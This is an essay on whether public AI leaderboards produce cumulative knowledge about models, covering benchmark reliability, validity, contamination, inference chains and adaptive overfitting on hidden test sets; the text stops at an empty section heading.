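# Can public AI leaderboards produce cumulative knowledge about models?

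## What leaderboards report and what it would mean for results to accumulate

A leaderboard of AI models is a public list that ranks models by some measure of performance and is updated as new ones appear. Most leaderboards use at least one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark results can support, traces the practice to the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded research that promised major advances in machine intelligence, and it wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It gave researchers public data to build their systems on and judged those systems on data they had not seen.

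Companies now use leaderboard results to sell their models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators also rely on benchmarks under the EU's AI Act to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Such uses rest on the assumption that the rankings amount to knowledge about the models. Whether they do depends first on what a leaderboard entry contains.

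### How an entry comes about

Suppose an evaluator wants to place a model on a mathematics leaderboard whose task set is 200 questions with stored answers. The evaluator picks a particular version of the model and runs it through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to give the model the questions and collect its answers. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, either by matching it against the stored answer or by having another model grade it. The model's score is the average of those numbers, and its rank is its position when all the models are sorted by score.

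Any of these choices can change the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one prominent index at its "max" effort setting but tied with its rivals at 62 points at the "xhigh" setting. Scores also rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind that index, upgraded its grader models in August, although the tested models had not changed. Outsiders often cannot trace such effects. The research institute Epoch AI observes that benchmark administrators frequently leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls randomness in the answers). Epoch AI itself runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, and publishes a margin of error. By contrast, public leaderboards typically give only a single score per benchmark or results from a handful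 of prompt settings, according to *CreditAudit* (2026).

The people who run a leaderboard are often not the ones who evaluated the models on it. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, examined 1,045 leaderboards for large models. On 62% of them, operators copied scores from papers and other online sources, or contributors sent in scores they had measured themselves. On 41%, the operators or independent judges ran the models (some leaderboards did both). Much of the first figure comes from one site, Papers With Code, which hosted 54% of the leaderboards and let registered users add, edit and delete results. Almost a fifth of all the leaderboards gave no link to a publication, codebase or website for the models they ranked.

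### Tests, votes and indices

Leaderboards come in three kinds. The first kind ranks models on a fixed test, with the same questions and marking for every model. A current example, AA-Omniscience v1.1, measures factual recall and penalises invented answers, on a scale from −100 to +100. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

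Other leaderboards collect users' votes. On Arena, the best-known of these, visitors chat with models, compare the answers and vote for the better one without knowing which model wrote it. A statistical method, usually the Bradley-Terry model, estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and produces ratings like those of chess players. The table for 23–29 November 2026, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 ± 5 from 28,856. ITHome adds that gaps within the margin count as ties, and that the ratings reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability.

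An index combines many tests into one number. Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. It is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, counts for 15%, so a ten-point gain on it raises the index by 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58. Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it with 59, and by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

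### Score, rank and property

Readers of leaderboards often treat three claims as one: "model A scored 80% on this test", "A ranks above B", and "A is better at mathematics".

Taken literally, the claim about the score is a record of what happened, and it is true if the evaluator ran the stated version through the stated harness and counted correctly. But most people read it as an estimate of how A would do on new questions of the same sort. For that reading, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the model be independent of the test questions (nobody trained it on them, for instance), that the questions be independent draws from one population, and that there be enough of them. For example, with 200 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with scores anywhere from 74% to 86%.

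Ranking A above B requires testing both models under the same conditions and finding a gap larger than chance would produce. Suppose B scores 76% on the same 200 questions. The comparison depends on the questions where their results differ. If A solved 20 that B missed, and B solved 12 that A missed, A leads by eight questions, or four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. That lead is too small to rule out chance. A ranking can hold where scores do not, because models may keep the same order on a harder test that lowers all their scores. But a ranking also gives less information about how good the models are. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) notes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but the test may have been so easy that neither is any good.

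Calling a model "better at mathematics" is a claim about more than its performance on one test. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the ranking hold on other relevant tests and that the tests cover what "mathematics" means. Coverage is easy to get wrong. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, sorted pictures into 1,000 classes, 120 of which were dog breeds, so a high score partly reflected an ability to tell dog breeds apart.

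Burden describes the same step as a move from performance to capability, meaning what a model can do when it is set up to do its best. In his example, a robot's success rate of 80% on a set of mazes depends on which mazes the tester chose. The claim that the robot reliably solves mazes up to a certain size would stay true if the tester changed the mix, but making that claim requires working out how size affects a maze's difficulty. Claims about honesty or caution need different evidence, because they usually concern a propensity, meaning what the model tends to do in ordinary use, regardless of what it can do.

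An index combines several tests, so it is even harder to say what property it measures. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 was stronger on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was stronger on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each test gets.

### Ways a measurement can fail

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. Arena's can be roughly checked because ITHome also published the table for 12–18 October in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 1507 points both then and six weeks later, while Gemini 4 Argon went from 1525 to 1520. These two comparisons are informative because both models had gathered several times as many votes in between. For older models, the two counts presumably share most of their votes, so agreement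 is weak evidence of reliability. Ranks moved more than ratings because a rank depends on which other models are on the list. Opus 5.5 fell from second place to fifth on an unchanged rating because three new models entered above it, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 16th to 22nd while staying at 1488 points.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed images with drains from the data, performance dropped by more than 20%.

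A score is a valid measure of skill only if the test is independent of the model's training data. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in that data, breaks this independence. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved those posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests it relied on memory rather than skill.

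A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index for this reason in September 2026. Two models that score 99% may still differ greatly, but only on questions outside the test.

Leaderboards are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. This can happen without cheating, since a developer who learns which formats and tricks raise a score, and trains for them, can raise it without improving anything else. Artificial Analysis has responded by basing 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder to train on the questions but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

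### How far two orderings agree

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). An example could use four models that appear on both the Intelligence Index of early November 2026 and Arena's general list from the end of that month.

| Model | Index score | Index place | Arena rating | Arena place | Difference in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
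| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 1 | 1527 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 | 1507 | 3 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | 50 | 3 | 1512 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 4 | 1502 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's formula for n models is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 2 and n is 4, which gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's coefficient compares the order of each pair of models. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, so the result is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

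Both numbers deserve suspicion, even though they look high. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those have a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher with any given order, so a random order would do as well one time in six. The calculation also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder are eight index points apart, but their Arena ratings are within each other's margins of error. The two sites also didn't run every model at the same setting. A rank correlation is more informative when it covers many models of similar strength, because almost any test will rank a very strong model above a very weak one.

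### What accumulation would require

Knowledge accumulates when later results refine or correct earlier ones. For leaderboards, this comes down to four conditions.

Results must remain comparable over time. Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index in August 2026 with 63, and the newer Opus 5.5 led in October with 58, but the tests had changed in between, so the two scores are not on the same scale. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Progress Index meant to track models on one continuous scale. Statisticians also have methods for this problem, such as item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together.

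Independent parties must be able to reproduce the results. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for repeating the published results.

For leaderboard results to accumulate, they must transfer to tasks outside the test and be able to refute a stated claim about a model. Results can refute the claim "Model A can do university mathematics" if whoever makes it says beforehand which results would count against it. Saying that Model A is in first place implies nothing about the model beyond its rank on the list.

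A busy leaderboard may produce little cumulative knowledge, as a hypothetical one called ReasonRank shows. It opens with 500 logic puzzles, and developers report their own scores, obtained with prompts they keep private. After a year the best models reach 97%, and the operators replace half the puzzles with harder ones. A year later, they replace the answer key with an AI grader. Nobody retests the old models, most of which their developers have withdrawn. By the fourth year the site lists 300 models and charts the top score over time, and newspapers present the chart as the progress of machine reasoning.

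The chart combines scores from three different tests. Outsiders cannot reproduce any entry because they don't have the prompts or the withdrawn models. Nobody has compared the ranking with performance on any other reasoning task. When a leading model fails at simple planning, the operators say that planning is a different kind of reasoning and add a category for it. Each update was sensible on its own, but readers still cannot tell from the site whether this year's winner reasons better than the first year's.

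### Two views of what rankings do

In his article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which accompanies his 2025 book of the same name, computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that competition on benchmarks drove progress in machine learning, though he accepts the usual complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks and argues that they proved more stable than expected. In image recognition, models kept their order on new datasets even where their accuracies did not carry over. He has reservations about extending this argument to today's leaderboards, because language models have seen unknown amounts of test-like material in training, and because adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top.

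The opposing view holds that rankings follow reputation and fashion. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and found benchmarking closely linked to marketing, investment and a competitive culture in which getting the top score matters more than explaining it. They selected works that criticise benchmarks, so their review can show what goes wrong but not how often. Users may also judge models by reputation. The researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) all preferred rankings by vote to fixed tests, and they wanted to know who was voting and which institutions backed a model. They may have been deferring to famous names or simply checking for conflicts of interest.

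If rankings record something about the models, the order should stay largely the same when the questions, harness or evaluator change, and it should help predict results on tasks that nobody had trained for. If rankings depend on reputation and fashion instead, people should choose benchmarks by the standing of the institutions that make them, and the developers with the most opportunity to tune for the test should rank near the top. Both may be partly true, since competition can spur engineers to build better models even when the results reveal little about what improved.

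## Theoretical arguments about whether scores can add up without a theory

In the 1970s, some prominent psychologists doubted that decades of careful experiments in their field were adding up to a science, and several of their reasons also apply to leaderboards.

### Experiments that never combine

Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, wrote *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973) as a commentary on all the papers at a symposium on cognition. He praised the papers but could not see how they fitted together. He listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had discovered and then studied further, and 24 either-or questions that guided their work, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or in parallel. Researchers tired of these questions without settling them. Newell imagined thirty more years of the same work, with another hundred phenomena and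 forty more questions, and still could not see it producing a science of the mind.

Newell saw two causes. The first was that researchers averaged over people who did the same task by different methods, so the average may describe a procedure that nobody used. For example, if each person learns a rule in one sudden step, but at a different moment, the group average rises smoothly and wrongly suggests gradual learning. Newell's rule was therefore to "never average over methods". The second cause was that each new paper took over only a loose verbal summary of earlier results, so nobody could tell whether old and new findings were compatible.

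In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) wrote that a theory in a developed science either joins the body of tested knowledge or is refuted by contrary facts. In social and clinical psychology, he argued, theories instead went through enthusiasm, inconsistent results and ad hoc excuses until people lost interest. One of his examples is the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers on it from the 1960s concluded that nobody yet knew how real groups compared with individuals. Meehl (1990) repeated the complaint but allowed for some striking exceptions.

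Neither man was writing about tests of AI, but together they supply an argument that sceptics can use against leaderboards:

1. Researchers test one thing at a time, without a theory that relates the tests to one another.
2. Test-takers can reach the same result by different methods, and the result does not reveal which.
3. Each study passes on a summary and leaves the detail behind.
4. Claims disappear because interest moves on, not because evidence refutes them.
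5. So more results of the same kind will not add up to knowledge.

### How far the argument fits leaderboards

Leaderboards mostly test one thing at a time, and a review of 445 language-model benchmarks documents weaknesses in how they measure what they claim to measure. But in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) points out that psychologists struggle to put the same participants through many tests, whereas an evaluator can easily run the same model on one more benchmark. Evaluators can therefore collect results that could be combined, provided they use the same model version and settings.

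Newell's point about methods applies fully to leaderboards. Suppose two models each answer 140 of 200 mathematics questions correctly. The first has seen none of the questions before and solves 70% of them. The second has memorised 50 of the answers and solves 60% of the remaining 150. They tie on the leaderboard, but on new questions the first would score 70% and the second 60%. AI researchers are better equipped to find this out than Newell's colleagues were. They can restart a model from the same state, reword a question or take away a tool, and see whether the answer changes, but a ranking by average score includes none of these results.

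The average also hides changes on individual questions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with two questions, each with irrelevant text added. If the model's score rises by 0.2 on one and falls by 0.2 on the other, the average change is zero, although the average size of the change is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median net change was under one percentage point, while the median size of the change per question was nearly seven. Leaderboard operators could preserve this information by publishing item-level data, the record of each answer to each question.

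Meehl blamed "baffled boredom" for psychological theories fading away without a verdict. It is less clear that claims about models fade in the same way. Models now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and researchers regard it as solved. Those results settled whether machines can read such digits. The wider claims that people attach to benchmarks are more at risk of fading this way. If a field treats high scores on a test as signs of "language understanding" and replaces the test once models reach the ceiling, nobody has found out whether those models understood language.

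Meehl also blamed the way psychologists tested their theories. They usually checked whether two groups differed at all, and since almost any two groups differ slightly, a large enough sample will nearly always show a difference. The claim "A ranks above B" has the same weakness. Two different models hardly ever have exactly the same underlying success rate, so with enough questions one will come out ahead, and finding that it does is not a test of any particular idea about either model.

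Meehl's remedy was to predict numbers or, failing that, ranges or orderings. Ten models can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a theory that correctly predicted the ranking before anyone ran the benchmark would deserve some credit, though less if ranking the models by size worked equally well. Leaderboards usually report rankings that nobody predicted.

### The common task defence

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that machine learning has made great progress without an agreed theory. DARPA's common task framework requires researchers to agree only on a concrete problem, public data, a measure of error and a hidden set of examples for judging the results. Researchers with opposite ideas about why neural networks work can compete to recognize the same handwritten digits, and both have to accept the outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that this takes hardly any theory of measurement, because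 the average error on the hidden examples estimates the average error on further examples from the same source.

Benchmark competitions have an impressive record. On ImageNet, reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and engineers adopted techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation because they improved ImageNet results. In biology, teams have competed since 1994 in CASP, a challenge to predict protein structures. Freiesleben and Zezulka, citing the statistician David Donoho's 2024 essay *Data Science at the Singularity*, count it among the oldest scientific contests of this kind. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that far outperformed every earlier method in CASP.

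Newell thought AI was in better shape than psychology. He wrote that it had "the ingredients of accumulation", because challengers kept producing programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. But he was describing an accumulation of programs. A team can learn from a leaderboard that a training technique works, adopt it and build on it, and still not know what the resulting model can do outside the test. The common task record is strong evidence of progress in building models, but weaker evidence that people know more about the models they have built.

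The defence also depends on the task being narrow. DARPA adopted the framework to get away from grand promises about machine intelligence, and Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that people are again making claims about general capability, now based on benchmark scores. A common task can show that one model reads a set of digits better than another, but somebody has to define reasoning before a task can show that one model reasons better.

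One of Newell's remedies for psychology was to build a single program that could perform many experimental tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on such a system, SOAR, until his death in 1992. Newell presented SOAR as a theory of cognition. A language model today is also a single program that does many tasks, but it does not serve his purpose because it still needs a theory to explain it.

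### Giving "reasoning" a meaning that results can contradict

Meehl (1998) wrote in *Power of Quantitative Thinking* that a good science connects three things: numbers for its observations, statistics that summarise them, and a mathematical account of the entities in its theories. Leaderboards have scores and averages, but usually no account of the property underlying them.

In 1955, Meehl and Lee Cronbach had proposed a way to supply such a theory. They argued that a property nobody can observe directly gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations that tie it to other properties and to observable things. Anyone who claims a test measures the property is committed to those relations, which data can contradict.

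Freiesleben works through what this would require for "reasoning" in language models. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among those broad abilities. The theory predicts, for example, that reasoning should rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

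Researchers then build a test for each narrow task. A test of sequence continuation might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Its questions have to represent the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Two sequence tests built by different people should give strongly correlated scores. Reasoning scores used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should also correlate with how well models fill them in.

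The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores, and researchers check across many models whether it correlates with other scores as the theory predicts. Suppose it correlates at 0.7 with working memory, as predicted, but also at 0.7 with emotional intelligence, where the theory predicts a weaker correlation. The test has failed, because it measures something that affects scores on all the benchmarks, perhaps skill at following instructions. Readers couldn't detect this from a leaderboard that shows only the reasoning score.

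Freiesleben would start from the human theory of reasoning because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. An obvious objection is that the theory describes people, and he concedes that reasoning may occupy a different place in a language model.

A harder problem arises when the data and the theory disagree. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory. Either the tests are poor or the theory does not fit language models, and researchers cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are immature. But researchers who can always blame the benchmark can make the same ad hoc excuses that Meehl complained about. A network makes a claim refutable only if researchers say in advance which results would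 make them give up the claim.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects this approach. He holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, and writes that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that nobody can yet say what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris. Freiesleben argues that it would be too strict to stop talking about capabilities until they find more, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

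That reply answers Borsboom's demand for a real attribute better than it answers his worry about causes. If some developers train on the questions from several reasoning and memory benchmarks and others do not, the first group's models will score higher on all of those benchmarks. The scores will then correlate as the theory leads researchers to expect, but the cause will be contamination.

Reynolds reports a related case in which Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The results showed the expected correlations, such as 0.47 between sexism and racism. But ranking the models by questionnaire did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour in matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Evaluators can accept Borsboom's point without settling what exists inside a model. They can vary one suspected cause at a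 time, such as by replacing familiar questions with new ones, and see whether the scores change.

Even a well-defined property may not fit on a single scale. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a formal theory of when numbers can represent AI capabilities, so that the field can move from leaderboards to cumulative understanding. He builds partly on the representational theory of measurement, under which numbers can represent a relation such as "at least as capable as" only if the relation has the right structure. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

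Benchmark results need not obey that rule, as three models and three tests show:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Model A might beat model B on two of three tests, while B beats C on two and C beats A on two. If "more capable" means winning most of the tests, no set of scores can give the more capable model in every pair the higher number. An index would still rank the three models, but the ranking would come from the test weights and the sizes of the gaps between scores. Perrier's paper, a short outline of a research programme, identifies what is missing but does not yet supply it.

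### Which conclusions need which assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what would justify each conclusion that people draw from a score. They adapt their method from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, and write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. More ambitious inferences require more assumptions. The examples below apply their five inferences to mathematics.

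| Inference | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on new questions of this sort | The test is independent of the model, and the questions are independent draws from one population and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would keep its score or rank on other mathematics benchmarks | Results hold across related problems and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
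| Conceptualisation | It is good at mathematics | The problems, the choice of questions and the scoring rule capture what mathematics involves |
| Predictability | No model could do better at this task | The models are varied, the data are plentiful and nothing relevant is missing from them |
| Decision | A school should use it to mark homework | The choice serves the school's aims, treats groups fairly and does no wider harm |

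For a theoretical property such as reasoning, they add Kane's requirement of a theory that explains the property and how it relates to other properties. This requirement brings back the nomological network.

The method can narrow a claim without discarding it. ImageNet's scoring rule counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct. Guesses of two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counted as an error, although all five are plausible for a dog in a street. Because of such flaws, and because scores dropped sharply on other image collections, Freiesleben and Zezulka do not accept ImageNet error rates as a measure of image classification in general. They still accept the rankings, which held up much better, as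 a way to track engineering progress.

Their other case gave the opposite result, an unstable ranking but a useful finding. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time.

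But all the models did badly, which supports the modest conclusion that such outcomes are hard to predict with the data usually available. It does not show that they are unpredictable in principle, because the dataset was small for its number of variables, and interviews with 40 of the families revealed influences that the survey had missed. A benchmark can therefore add to knowledge through what its entries have in common, even when their ranking is mostly noise.

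### Why sound links can make an unsound chain

People who use leaderboards to choose a model usually draw several of these inferences in a row, often from studies by different groups. Reynolds describes a typical chain that starts with a model's answers to benchmark questions, which are all a leaderboard records. It then moves to the output of an application built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and finally the consequences under some policy.

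Reynolds calls an inference projectible if there is good reason to extend it from observed cases to a stated set of new ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noted that every emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis "emeralds are green" but also fits "emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and otherwise blue". Benchmark results have the same ambiguity. Success on a legal test fits both "this model is good at legal reasoning" and "this model is good at questions that come with the relevant text attached". These descriptions predict different results only when the model has to find the law itself, so more questions with the text attached cannot show which is right.

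Reynolds's central claim is that warrant for each of two inferences, C₁ and C₂, does not guarantee warrant for C₁ followed by C₂:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two studies can both be correct and still not support a conclusion that combines them. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the text is supplied with them, and a separate study shows that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the search might miss a decisive precedent in 20% of cases. A fifth of the memos would then be seriously defective, and neither study would have detected it, since the benchmark never tested searching and the reviewers looked only for invented citations. Reynolds would catch such gaps by comparing the system tested, the population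 of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period across the studies being combined.

Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when the studies match on all five points. Let B be a model's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective and Z whether the final memo is. The quantity that a user needs is

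P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft outcomes d.

A study of human review usually estimates P(Z | D), the chance of a defective memo given the draft, averaged over all models. Putting that in place of P(Z | D, B) assumes that review works equally well whichever model wrote the draft. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| | Leaderboard leader | Lower-ranked model |
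|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 5 | 40 |
| Defective memos predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |
| Defective memos in fact | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. The lower-ranked model invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the leader leaves out precedents, and omissions are harder to notice. The benchmark ranked the drafts correctly and the catch rate is accurate, but the finished memos rank in the opposite order from the leaderboard.

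A law firm could avoid the chain by testing the finished memos on its own cases. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark evidence rather than confirming it. When the firm tests only one application, the benchmark score is the same for every case, so it cannot explain which cases fail. If every serious user runs a private test of a single product, many people may make good decisions without anyone learning whether leaderboard scores predict anything. To find that out, somebody has to run several systems on the same cases from outside the benchmark and compare the results with their leaderboard scores.

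Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach already had room for these assumptions, and says his contribution is a procedure for finding them. He does not reject benchmarks in general. A chain of studies can be extended if each study samples the cases that the previous one reached, tests the assumptions connecting the two, and carries the uncertainty forward. Counting the domains in which a model does well cannot replace this work, because a model that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may have a general ability or may only be good at short questions in familiar formats.

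### What the evidence should look like on each view

These arguments yield predictions that studies of real leaderboards can check.

| Kind of study | If the sceptics are right | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a benchmark with new questions or another harness | Models of similar strength change places | Models keep their order, even if all the scores fall |
| Comparing tests across many models | Tests of the same property agree no better than tests of different properties | Tests of the same property agree better with one another than with the rest |
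| Tracking benchmarks over the years | People drop benchmarks and leave the claims about them unsettled | Results confirm or refute stated claims, and later benchmarks build on them |
| Predicting performance on outside tasks | Scores add little to what a model's size or release date already predicts | Scores predict results that nobody had seen when making the prediction |
| Checking rankings of honesty or caution | Models that rank well on the test behave no better in use | The ranking matches behaviour in use |

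Rising top scores are consistent with the arguments in both columns, since engineers can build better models without learning much about them. The arguments in each column could also be correct for different claims. Rankings on narrow, well-defined tasks may be valid while rankings of "reasoning" or "safety" are not, because the broader claims require more assumptions.

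## Experiments that repeat a benchmark under changed conditions

If a leaderboard records something about the models, its results should hold when the benchmark is repeated under changed conditions. Researchers have checked this by collecting new questions, giving every model the same training for the test, and changing the scoring code or the evaluation harness. Much of this work began because researchers worried that a test becomes less informative as people use it.

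### How a hidden test wears out

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, keeps the correct answers to its tests secret. Contestants submit a list of answers, see a score and try again. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A contestant who keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit the model to those particular questions, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting. The score will then rise more than performance on new questions does.

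Testing many models does little harm if nobody uses the scores to choose the next one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound. For k models fixed in advance and a test of n questions, the chance that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

When one model answers 4,000 questions, its measured rate is within 2.1 percentage points of its true rate with 95% probability. For 1,000 models, the margin that covers all of them at once with the same probability is only 3.6 points.

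The bound no longer applies once contestants react to their scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker

1. submits many lists of random answers,
2. keeps the lists that got at least half the questions right, and
3. answers each question the way most of the kept lists did.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong on the scored questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the attacker keeps about 500 lists that average 50.6%. Their majority vote should score about 61% on those questions but 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 4,000 public and 8,000 private questions. Under Kaggle's rules, the attack strongly inflated the public score, while the private score stayed at chance.

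Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η and starts with no best result.
2. For each submission, the organiser measures the error rate on the hidden test.
3. If that rate is below the last published rate by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it.
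4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old rate again.

Here is an invented run with a step of one percentage point:

| Submission | Measured error | Needed for a new score | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | anything | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.3% | below 29% | 28% |
| 4 | 27.4% | below 27% | 28% |
| 5 | 26.2% | below 27% | 26% |
| 6 | 25.8% | below 25% | 26% |

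Submissions 2, 4 and 6 each beat all earlier ones, but by too little for the contestant to be told. Each new published figure is at least a point lower than the last, so the contestant can see only about 100 of them, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that with a well-chosen step, the gap between the published best result and the true one grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Under Kaggle's rules, the gap can grow with √k. The guarantee covers only the best result so far, so the Ladder would not suit a leaderboard meant to give every entry an accurate score.

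*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best scores the Ladder publishes, and proposes publishing an estimate from resampled data instead. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the error bound by adding randomness.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, under the Ladder's rules, and the ranking hardly changed. They compared the contest's leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. Most of the order in the top ten could have been due to chance, even with thousands of test examples.

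AI benchmarks can be reused far more heavily relative to their size. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if nobody had adapted to those scores, the bound above would allow at least one of them to be off by 25 points. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

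### New questions for old benchmarks

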